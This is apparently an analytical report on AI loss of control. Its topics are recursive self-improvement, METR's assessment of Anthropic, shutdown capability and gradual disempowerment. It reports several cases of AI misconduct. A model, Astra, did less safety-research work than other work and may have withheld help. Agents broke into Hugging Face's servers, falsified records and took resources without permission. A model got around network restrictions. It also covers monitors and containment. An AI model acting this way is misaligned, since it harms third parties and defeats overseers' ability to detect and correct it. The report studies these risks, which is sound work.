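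Searching Astra's reasoning for open admissions would have missed most of the gap. It was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI removed the refusals and the runs in which the model wrote that it would quietly withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points when the researchers also removed every run with even a passing ethical worry. OpenAI says the simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. The company found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, but it could not rule out motives that the model had not written down.

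Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July intrusion, gave her own view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She called the incident a major warning shot and wrote that it might be the last one people get. The agents crashed a server and set off alarms, yet OpenAI took weeks to understand what was happening. An equally capable but much quieter agent could have operated for months before OpenAI understood.

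### Chips, power and data centres

The strongest reason to think people could stop a rogue AI is that it would need machines. Advanced models run on specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite photographs. They also need cooling, spare parts and technicians. AI systems cannot yet run a power grid or replace a failed chip without people, so an AI that defeated every software control would still depend on work that people could refuse to do.

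This argument is very strong when an AI needs a whole data centre, for example to train its successor, but weaker when copies only have to keep running. A developer may need many thousands of chips to train a model, but one copy can run on a single server or a small group of them, and the world has far too many servers to watch individually. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before people detect it. The study recommends that governments track computing power and help developers protect their models' weights.

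Shutting down a data centre is also difficult because it may run much else besides AI. A cloud provider that cuts the power to a building to stop one customer's agent may also cut off a hospital's records or a supermarket's deliveries. Shutdowns will do more harm as more of ordinary life moves onto the same machines. The prospect of serious harm would make officials hesitate, which would give a hidden system more time.

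In 2025 Michael Vermeer, also at RAND, examined three ways to fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised software to hunt the AI or compete with it for computers. He doubted that existing tools would be effective. The first two would do enormous harm to people, and the third would release another program that its makers might not be able to recall. His scenario assumes that all earlier measures have failed, so it is mainly a reason to act before an AI spreads.

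### Who can give the order

No single organisation controlled all the systems involved in the July attack. OpenAI ran the agents, Hugging Face owned the servers they attacked, and another company hosted the account where the agents stored their files. For several days Hugging Face investigated an attacker it could not identify, while OpenAI did not know about the attack. All three cooperated once they had shared what they knew. Cooperation would be slower if the data centres were in rival countries, or if one of the owners did not want to admit what had happened.

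Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The July intrusion shows how hard it is to set them. Level 4 of the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale combines widespread incidents in real use, at least three warning signs in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. The July agents coordinated against human control, falsified records, took resources without permission and harmed another company, but they did so during a test. An official applying the scale strictly would therefore have rated the incident below Level 4, while one going by the damage might have chosen Level 4.

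Some authorities are trying to establish legal powers to stop AI. India's central bank published draft guidance in June that would require banks and other firms it regulates to be able to override, suspend or deactivate their models. In September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway called for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on systems that fail. The US government has meanwhile encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

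On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incidents, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a continuing danger to the public. Inc. Russia reports that he wants the court to order changes in how the company tests its models. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and argues that the suit singles it out for a risk that all large developers face. Unlike a voluntary promise, a court order could bind a company that did not want to stop. But lawsuits take months or years, and the July agents needed only a few days.

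### Will people stop when they can?

OpenAI has shown that it can stop its own systems and is sometimes willing to. After the July intrusion it locked away the weights of the main model and delayed its largest training runs, and in August it paused some training for two weeks. On 20 September a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It has since built a control system that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

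The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order. In July, nine days passed between the start of the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were involved. On 27 June, the staff on call had an alert and could have stopped the run but chose to let it continue, a decision that a faster switch would not have changed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

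Stopping for longer is harder because it gives competitors time to catch up. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

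Amodei may still have been sincere. He was asking the whole industry to slow down, and a company that slowed alone might lose its influence over the others. METR's estimate may not extend beyond well-specified tasks, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public, possibly in the largest such sale ever, and investors would have rewarded faster progress. Anthropic has called for a slowdown, but so far no slowdown has been measured.

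Companies have moved further on outside scrutiny than on restraint. In his essay, Amodei also proposed that independent evaluators work inside the leading companies, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. However, Apollo Research may study only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Evaluators with this access could help companies notice an incident like the one in July sooner. They can't order a company to stop, so that decision would remain with people who would lose money by stopping.

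## Could AI improve itself faster than people can respond?

People can correct a dangerous AI system only if they notice the problem in time. That could become much harder if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, because each generation might then arrive sooner than the last. The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the best-known early version of this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that one could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

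Good's premises do not guarantee an explosion. A machine might take ten years to design a better successor, and that successor might take twenty to design the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that an explosion might not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something that better AI cannot supply.

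Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that it can happen across a whole company, without any single program rewriting its own code. People, AI agents, automated tests and data centres can all contribute, as long as each round of improvements makes the next more productive.

### A simple model of the explosion

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let $A$ be the level of the software, so that doubling $A$ means getting the same performance from half the computing power. In a simple model, the growth rate of $A$ is

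$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{\,r-1}$$

The constant $k$ sets the starting speed, and $r$ depends on two opposing effects. Better software makes AI a better researcher, which speeds up the next discovery. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take longer. If the effects cancel out, $r$ is 1 and the software doubles at regular intervals. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes more.

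Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With $r = 1.2$, every doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by a factor of $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. The doublings take 6 months, then 5.2, then 4.5, and the whole infinite series has a finite sum:

$$6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + \dots = \frac{6}{1-2^{-0.2}} \approx 46 \text{ months}$$

With $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before: 6 months, then 6.9, then 7.9. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing down. The gap between the two cases is modest at first and then becomes enormous:

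| Improvement in software | Months if r = 0.8 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings (32 times) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 121 | 60 | 35 |
| 20 doublings (about a million times) | 605 | 120 | 43 |

For $r = 1.2$, the formula gives infinitely good software after 46 months, but only because it assumes that $r$ never changes and that a doubling can be as quick as the formula requires. If training a certain model takes 10²⁵ operations today, it would take about one operation after 83 doublings, which the formula reaches some 20 minutes before the 46 months are up. Long before then, experiments that take days to run would limit how fast the software improves, and the software would approach the best that the chips allow.

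The formula is therefore useful only for the early doublings. But those could be enough to cause trouble, since ten doublings would multiply what every existing chip can do by about a thousand.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues break $r$, which they call a total elasticity, into parts that researchers can try to measure:

$$r = a + b\,c$$

Here $a$ is the percentage by which 1 per cent better software changes the pace of discovery if the AI doing the research becomes no more capable. It is below 1 if ideas are getting harder to find. The second term is the feedback through AI itself, where $b$ is the percentage by which 1 per cent better software raises AI capabilities, and $c$ is the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in capabilities speeds up discovery. If $a$ is 0.4, $b$ is 0.8 and $c$ is 1, then $r$ is 1.2. If a shortage of chips for experiments halved $c$,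 $r$ would fall to 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of exploding.

Economists have found that $a$ is well below 1 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, and that steady progress has required more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software, including AI software, also find no self-sustaining acceleration without additional feedback. An explosion would therefore depend on AI's contribution to research.

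Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that contribution using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports since coding agents came into use suggest a figure of about 9 per cent. The feedback would then be about three-fifths as strong as it needs to be, and $r$ would be below 1. They stress that the data and the model are both very uncertain, and they think the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

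Progress can still be fast when $r$ is below 1 if companies keep adding researchers and chips. On one measure given by Cunningham and colleagues, matching GPT-2, a model from 2019, took 700 times less training by 2026 because of better algorithms. That means $A$ doubled about every nine months on average, while companies were adding both researchers and chips. Progress can even speed up this way, so faster progress alone does not show that AI is driving it.

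### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on AI's contribution comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by the research organisation METR. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks from 12 August. They saw figures on training, computing power and staffing, as well as test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

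According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the central measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was more cautious, judging overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, measured against March 2024 to October 2025.

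The result depends partly on which models the researchers include. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it adds newer models that Anthropic has not released. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests were analysed, and that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Some of Anthropic's gain may therefore have come from catching up with its competitors. METR also warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast.

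METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

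Anthropic's figures show a similar division of labour. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August, Claude completed most of the task from a high-level prompt, under human oversight, in 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did not reach full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

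#### Why a twelvefold gain may only double the pace

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. The employees answered with little effort, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Suppose a research project takes ten days, six for writing code and four for running experiments. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, it takes half a day, but the experiments still take four days. The whole project then takes 4.5 days, which is only about 2.2 times as fast as before. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast.

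Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a similar doubt about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. A literal fourfold gain would mean AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. The post describes this as very unlikely.

Measures of output are slightly stronger evidence than opinions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that, if that code is as good as before and no wordier, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. Some of his colleagues disagree, and it is a big assumption that the code is as good as before. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which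 software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests.

Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR's data from early 2025 showed that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 per cent slower. When METR tried again with newer tools, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Those who refused may well have been the people AI helped most, so the new data probably understate the benefit. The researchers also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once.

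#### What the public cannot check

Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence from the public version, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

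Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

Readers will have reason to examine that analysis closely. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In August, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR later compared the public and private versions of that report with other internal data and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring"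 (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

The results surprised some specialists. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

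Neither the 1.9 nor the 80 per cent shows that Good's explosion has begun. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly distinguishes a growing role for AI in research from a sustained process in which each improvement speeds up the next. Good coding tools could double the pace of research once without making it keep rising. To tell the difference, METR would need to see AI keep raising the pace after Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff, and no company is likely to stop adding them just to test this.

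### Task lengths in tests and at work

METR also produces the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. To estimate it, researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and find the task length at which the model's success rate drops to a chosen level, usually 50 per cent. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the first version combined three sets of tasks. The easiest were single steps in software work that took people 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest were problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours. This range let METR put very weak and very strong models on one scale.

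The newsletter Understanding AI lists 50 per cent horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizon had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

That change may have happened without AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and that the best explanation was reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People invented them, and a new method can speed up progress for a while without starting a loop of self-improvement.

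A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so it cannot reliably work alone for 12 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

#### Naam's comparison

In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared these test results with data from inside two AI companies. OpenAI and Google had published how often their models succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam corrected for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

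Naam compared these figures with a rule of thumb that the 80 per cent horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index. The rule predicts a horizon of about nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the real one, and about six hours at Google, 41 times the real one. The original AI 2027 scenario, an influential 2025 forecast of rapid self-improvement, was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam blames the tests, which favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. Real research is messier, and a system that does well on the neat parts may still fail at the whole job.

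Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, while a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast, as Naam notes. A task that takes an outsider two hours might take an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes. If this difference accounts for a full factor of ten, the remaining gap is about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

A steady exponential trend would also close even large gaps quickly. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, so if real horizons doubled every four months, they would close it in a little over two years. Naam replies that they are not growing that fast. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the test trend or AI 2027 predicted, so the gap is widening. But a few months of data from one company are also weak evidence of a trend, and its researchers may give the AI harder tasks as it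 improves.

Naam's figures do not contradict METR's finding at Anthropic. METR found that AI was mostly assisting researchers, and an assistant that often fails can still save a lot of time if people can spot its mistakes quickly. For example, a programmer who gets a usable draft from two attempts out of three may finish much sooner. Naam also used little data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable figures. His case is strong against the claim that a long test horizon proves AI will soon run research projects alone, but weaker against the more modest claim that AI has already made those projects faster.

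Naam questions how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. He says Anthropic's public record partly reflects the company catching up with competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growing spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but higher spending could still have contributed, since money also buys researchers, data and chips for experiments.

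### What could hold research back

In the ten-day project, faster coding soon stopped helping because the experiments still took four days. Cunningham and colleagues expect similar limits elsewhere. AI agents may write code well but lack the judgement to choose promising ideas, so progress would still depend on a fixed number of good researchers. Testing an idea may require training a model, which uses chips that the company also needs for its customers. High-quality data may run out. Any of these limits would reduce $b$ or $c$ in the formula, and an $r$ that started at 1.2 could fall below 1 well before the 46 months were up.

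Adding more AI agents does not always speed up research. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, a thousand agents may have to wait for the same answer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report by Phil Trammell, who argues that limits on working in parallel could delay an explosion even after AI has taken over all research.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted, for a different reason, that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward good outputs, and companies had been moving a growing share of their computing power into it. A company that raises that share from 1 to 50 per cent has fifty times as much computing power for reinforcement learning, but after that it can at most double the amount unless it buys more chips.

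Money can loosen some of these limits, because companies that earn more can buy more chips and so build better models to sell. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But power stations and chip factories take years to build, and Cunningham and colleagues think that shortages of electricity and capital, or slower growth in the wider economy, may eventually restrict computing power.

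Data may be less of a problem than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most improvements in algorithms let a model learn more from the same data. AI researchers might also find ways to test ideas on smaller models, which would ease the shortage of chips for experiments. This would work only if the ideas that improve small models also improve large ones.

METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data would stop further progress within 12 months. This is the best direct evidence against an early slowdown. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and says it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot judge it. Even if METR is right, the finding covers only one year at one company, while the explosion in the model takes almost four years.

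Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that AI might improve rapidly at a narrow set of skills, such as making training more efficient, without improving much at anything else. The loop would raise test scores and speed up research on algorithms but leave medicine or robotics almost unchanged. Such an explosion would transform the economy much less than Good expected. It could still be dangerous, because the narrow skills would include programming, and the July agents broke into Hugging Face mainly because they were good at working with software.

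### Less time to test, notice and correct

Some safety work takes a fixed amount of time however fast the research goes. Suppose thorough tests of a new model take two months. In the example with $r = 1.2$, the software takes six months to double at first, which leaves plenty of time for testing. After about 31 months, it doubles in less than two months, so by the time testers finished their report on one model, the company would have moved on to software twice as good. With $r = 0.8$, a doubling would then take more than ten months, and the testers would have more time than when they started.

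METR's assessment came close to this. Anthropic finished training three new models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, so at least one was completed while METR was still collecting evidence. The eleven weeks also covered only one company. By the time outsiders read the results, the company's staff and agents may already be working with a better model. The public cannot use a model or learn its test scores until the company releases it.

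The agents already make far more decisions than people could check by hand. According to Business Today, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. If the agents did ten times as much work and the share of serious cases stayed the same, people would have to investigate about 500 a week.

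Testers also have to replace their tests as models improve, because a test that takes months to build loses much of its value if the next model recognises it. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November in which investigating agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

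Faster AI research could also speed up safety work. If AI systems doubled the speed of monitoring, testing and interpretability along with everything else, people would not necessarily fall behind. Whether safety work keeps pace depends partly on what companies choose to fund. Anthropic estimated that in one week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, a figure it calls conservative. The pace of safety work also depends on whether AI systems do it as readily as other work, and GPT-6 Astra did less of the programming tasks that OpenAI had labelled as safety research.

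Some responses would stay slow even with excellent AI help. A regulator has to hear from the companies it regulates, a court has to give both sides time to prepare, and a parliament may need years to pass a law. If agents became twice as fast, they could do twice as much unnoticed work during a delay like OpenAI's nine days in July.

Companies can give people more time to respond by holding back a model or pausing its training, as OpenAI did several times this year. But the faster AI progresses, the further a company falls behind its competitors during a pause. Fast progress also gives companies a reason to let AI systems approve one another's work, because waiting for a person to make each decision delays the research.

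## Could people lose control of decisions without any AI resisting?

A company that lets its AI systems approve one another's work gives up some of its decisions, even though it can still switch every one of them off. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many such choices, each sensible on its own, could gradually leave people unable to change course, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

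### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the more important reason, they argue, is that none of the three could run without people. Companies have to pay workers, who then spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator cannot mistreat everyone at once. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

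AI could end this dependence. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate, and workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines could move to work that machines could not do. If AI can do nearly all of that work too, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. Wages might even rise at first. In a simplified model inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, they rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

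The nearest precedent for states is a country whose government is funded mainly by oil. Such a government needs little from its citizens, and political scientists have found that it often gives them little say. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and might also have automated police that would not refuse orders. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needed its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

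The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and habits have so far spread only through people, so those that harm people too much run out of followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a short prompt could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

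Competition makes it hard to refuse to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human oversight will be slower than rivals that don't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear a country that hands the job to AI. Few people will spend years learning a skill they expect AI to take over, which adds to the pressure.

One institution might correct another, for example if governments reined in companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can just as easily run the other way. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy can also create a similar problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would prevent poverty but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

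Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, either of which could be permanent. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. Only the other, absolute disempowerment, threatens survival, because AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to secure basic necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this path as a flowchart that runs from widespread use of AI through the loss of paid work to people being unable to afford to live.

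The argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped when AI could do 90 per cent of essential work, the people doing the other 10 per cent might have considerable bargaining power. A few thousand dockworkers can already hold up a country's trade by going on strike.

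### From advice to delegation at a bank

Suppose a bank with 200 loan officers buys software that estimates how likely each applicant is to repay. An officer reads the application, forms her own view and then looks at the estimate. If the software turns out to be bad, the bank can stop using it the same afternoon.

The software does well, so the bank changes the procedure. The officer now sees the software's recommendation first and has to write a justification only if she goes against it. Her managers raise her target to 100 applications a day, which leaves her less than five minutes for each, and she accepts nearly all of the recommendations. The bank can still truthfully tell its regulator that a person makes every decision.

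Eventually the software decides alone and the remaining staff deal with complaints. Going back to human decisions would mean hiring and training new loan officers, lending less in the meantime and charging more. If having a person assess an application costs $150, that adds 1.5 percentage points to the price of a one-year loan of $10,000. Customers who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere will leave.

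Reversal becomes costly before this last stage, at a moment that nobody is likely to notice. Once officers mostly approve recommendations, the bank has little reason to teach recruits how to assess an applicant without the software. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and their replacements never learn, the number of officers who can still do the job after $t$ years is

$$200 \times 0.9^t$$

That is about 70 after ten years and 24 after twenty, even if none of the original officers forgets anything.

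Returning loan decisions to people would be costly but far from impossible. Bankers once learned from books and colleagues how to assess loans, and they could do so again. A government could order every bank to keep some trained loan officers, so that no bank lost customers by keeping them. The override powers that India's central bank has proposed would help only if somebody at the lender could tell when the model was wrong.

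Delegation to AI would be harder to reverse in a whole society than in a bank, because the people who want to reverse it may themselves depend on AI. The regulator may check banks with similar software. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally pass every law but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. If the government also depends on taxes from AI companies, ordering those companies to scale back would cut its own budget. Delegation becomes irreversible only when everyone with the authority to end it depends on AI in ways like these.

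### How readily people defer to AI

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced dropped from 82 to 46 per cent.

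In a January 2026 paper, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania found something similar with chatbots. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions whose obvious answer was wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people who worked alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

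People who defer in this way are not necessarily being foolish. If those two effects hold whatever the chatbot's error rate, and it is right with probability $p$, access to it changes average accuracy by

$$25p - 15(1-p)$$

percentage points. The result is positive whenever $p$ is above 37.5 per cent. A much better chatbot would therefore make people more accurate on average, and they would have less and less reason to check it. This supports the gradual argument better than evidence of laziness would, because nobody has to make a mistake for the habit to spread.

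Other studies measured how using AI affects people's skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of cases before the centres adopted the system and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients but was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

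Randomised experiments have found that people learn less when AI does the work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students did better during practice, but 17 per cent worse than a control group in a later exam without GPT-4. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without one.

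Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Also in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300, and for distorted actions in roughly one in 6,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 17,000 in the second group daily. But the classification measured only potential, and the researchers could not see what users did afterwards.

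These results show that people defer to AI and can lose skills by relying on it, but not that a civilisation will lose the ability to govern itself. Most of the experiments lasted hours or weeks, and a doctor whose detection rate has fallen by six points can probably recover with practice. Airlines already make pilots train in simulators for emergencies that the autopilot cannot handle. In the Turkish experiment, a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

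Multiplying these numbers would not give a reliable estimate for 2050, because the six-point fall might level off, or institutions might notice it and make practice compulsory. The calculation about the bank is a better guide to the long run because it depends on what recruits learn rather than on how fast experienced staff forget. It also shows where people could intervene, since a bank that trained even a few recruits each year would always have officers who know the work.

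### What people can no longer do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This does not require people to command any particular machine. Lacking one ability can be enough to prevent someone from achieving a goal, as when a farmer with a great harvest goes hungry because he cannot cook. People could therefore lose control to AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence if they could no longer do something that mattered to them.

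Control in this sense has four requirements, and the bank could fail to meet any of them. Its managers must be able to set and change goals, which they cannot do if the software defines a good loan in a way they no longer understand. They need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting. They also need enough different responses to deal with the range of situations they face, as Ashby's law requires. Finally, the goals of the bank's parts must fit those of the whole, and software that maximises this quarter's lending may work against the bank's goal of surviving the next recession.

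The paper also distinguishes between levels of control. A passenger who lets a navigation app choose the route still chooses the destination, and may arrive sooner, so people who lose control of a small decision may still control a larger one. Handing over thousands of small decisions would therefore matter mainly if people also lost the ability to choose the larger goals or to take the small decisions back.

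This definition is practical because institutions can test themselves against it. A bank could run one branch without its software for a week and see whether the staff still made sound loans. The definition is also very broad. The paper counts courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence as an example of weakened control, and says the potential for such losses has long existed. Many such losses could be reversed.

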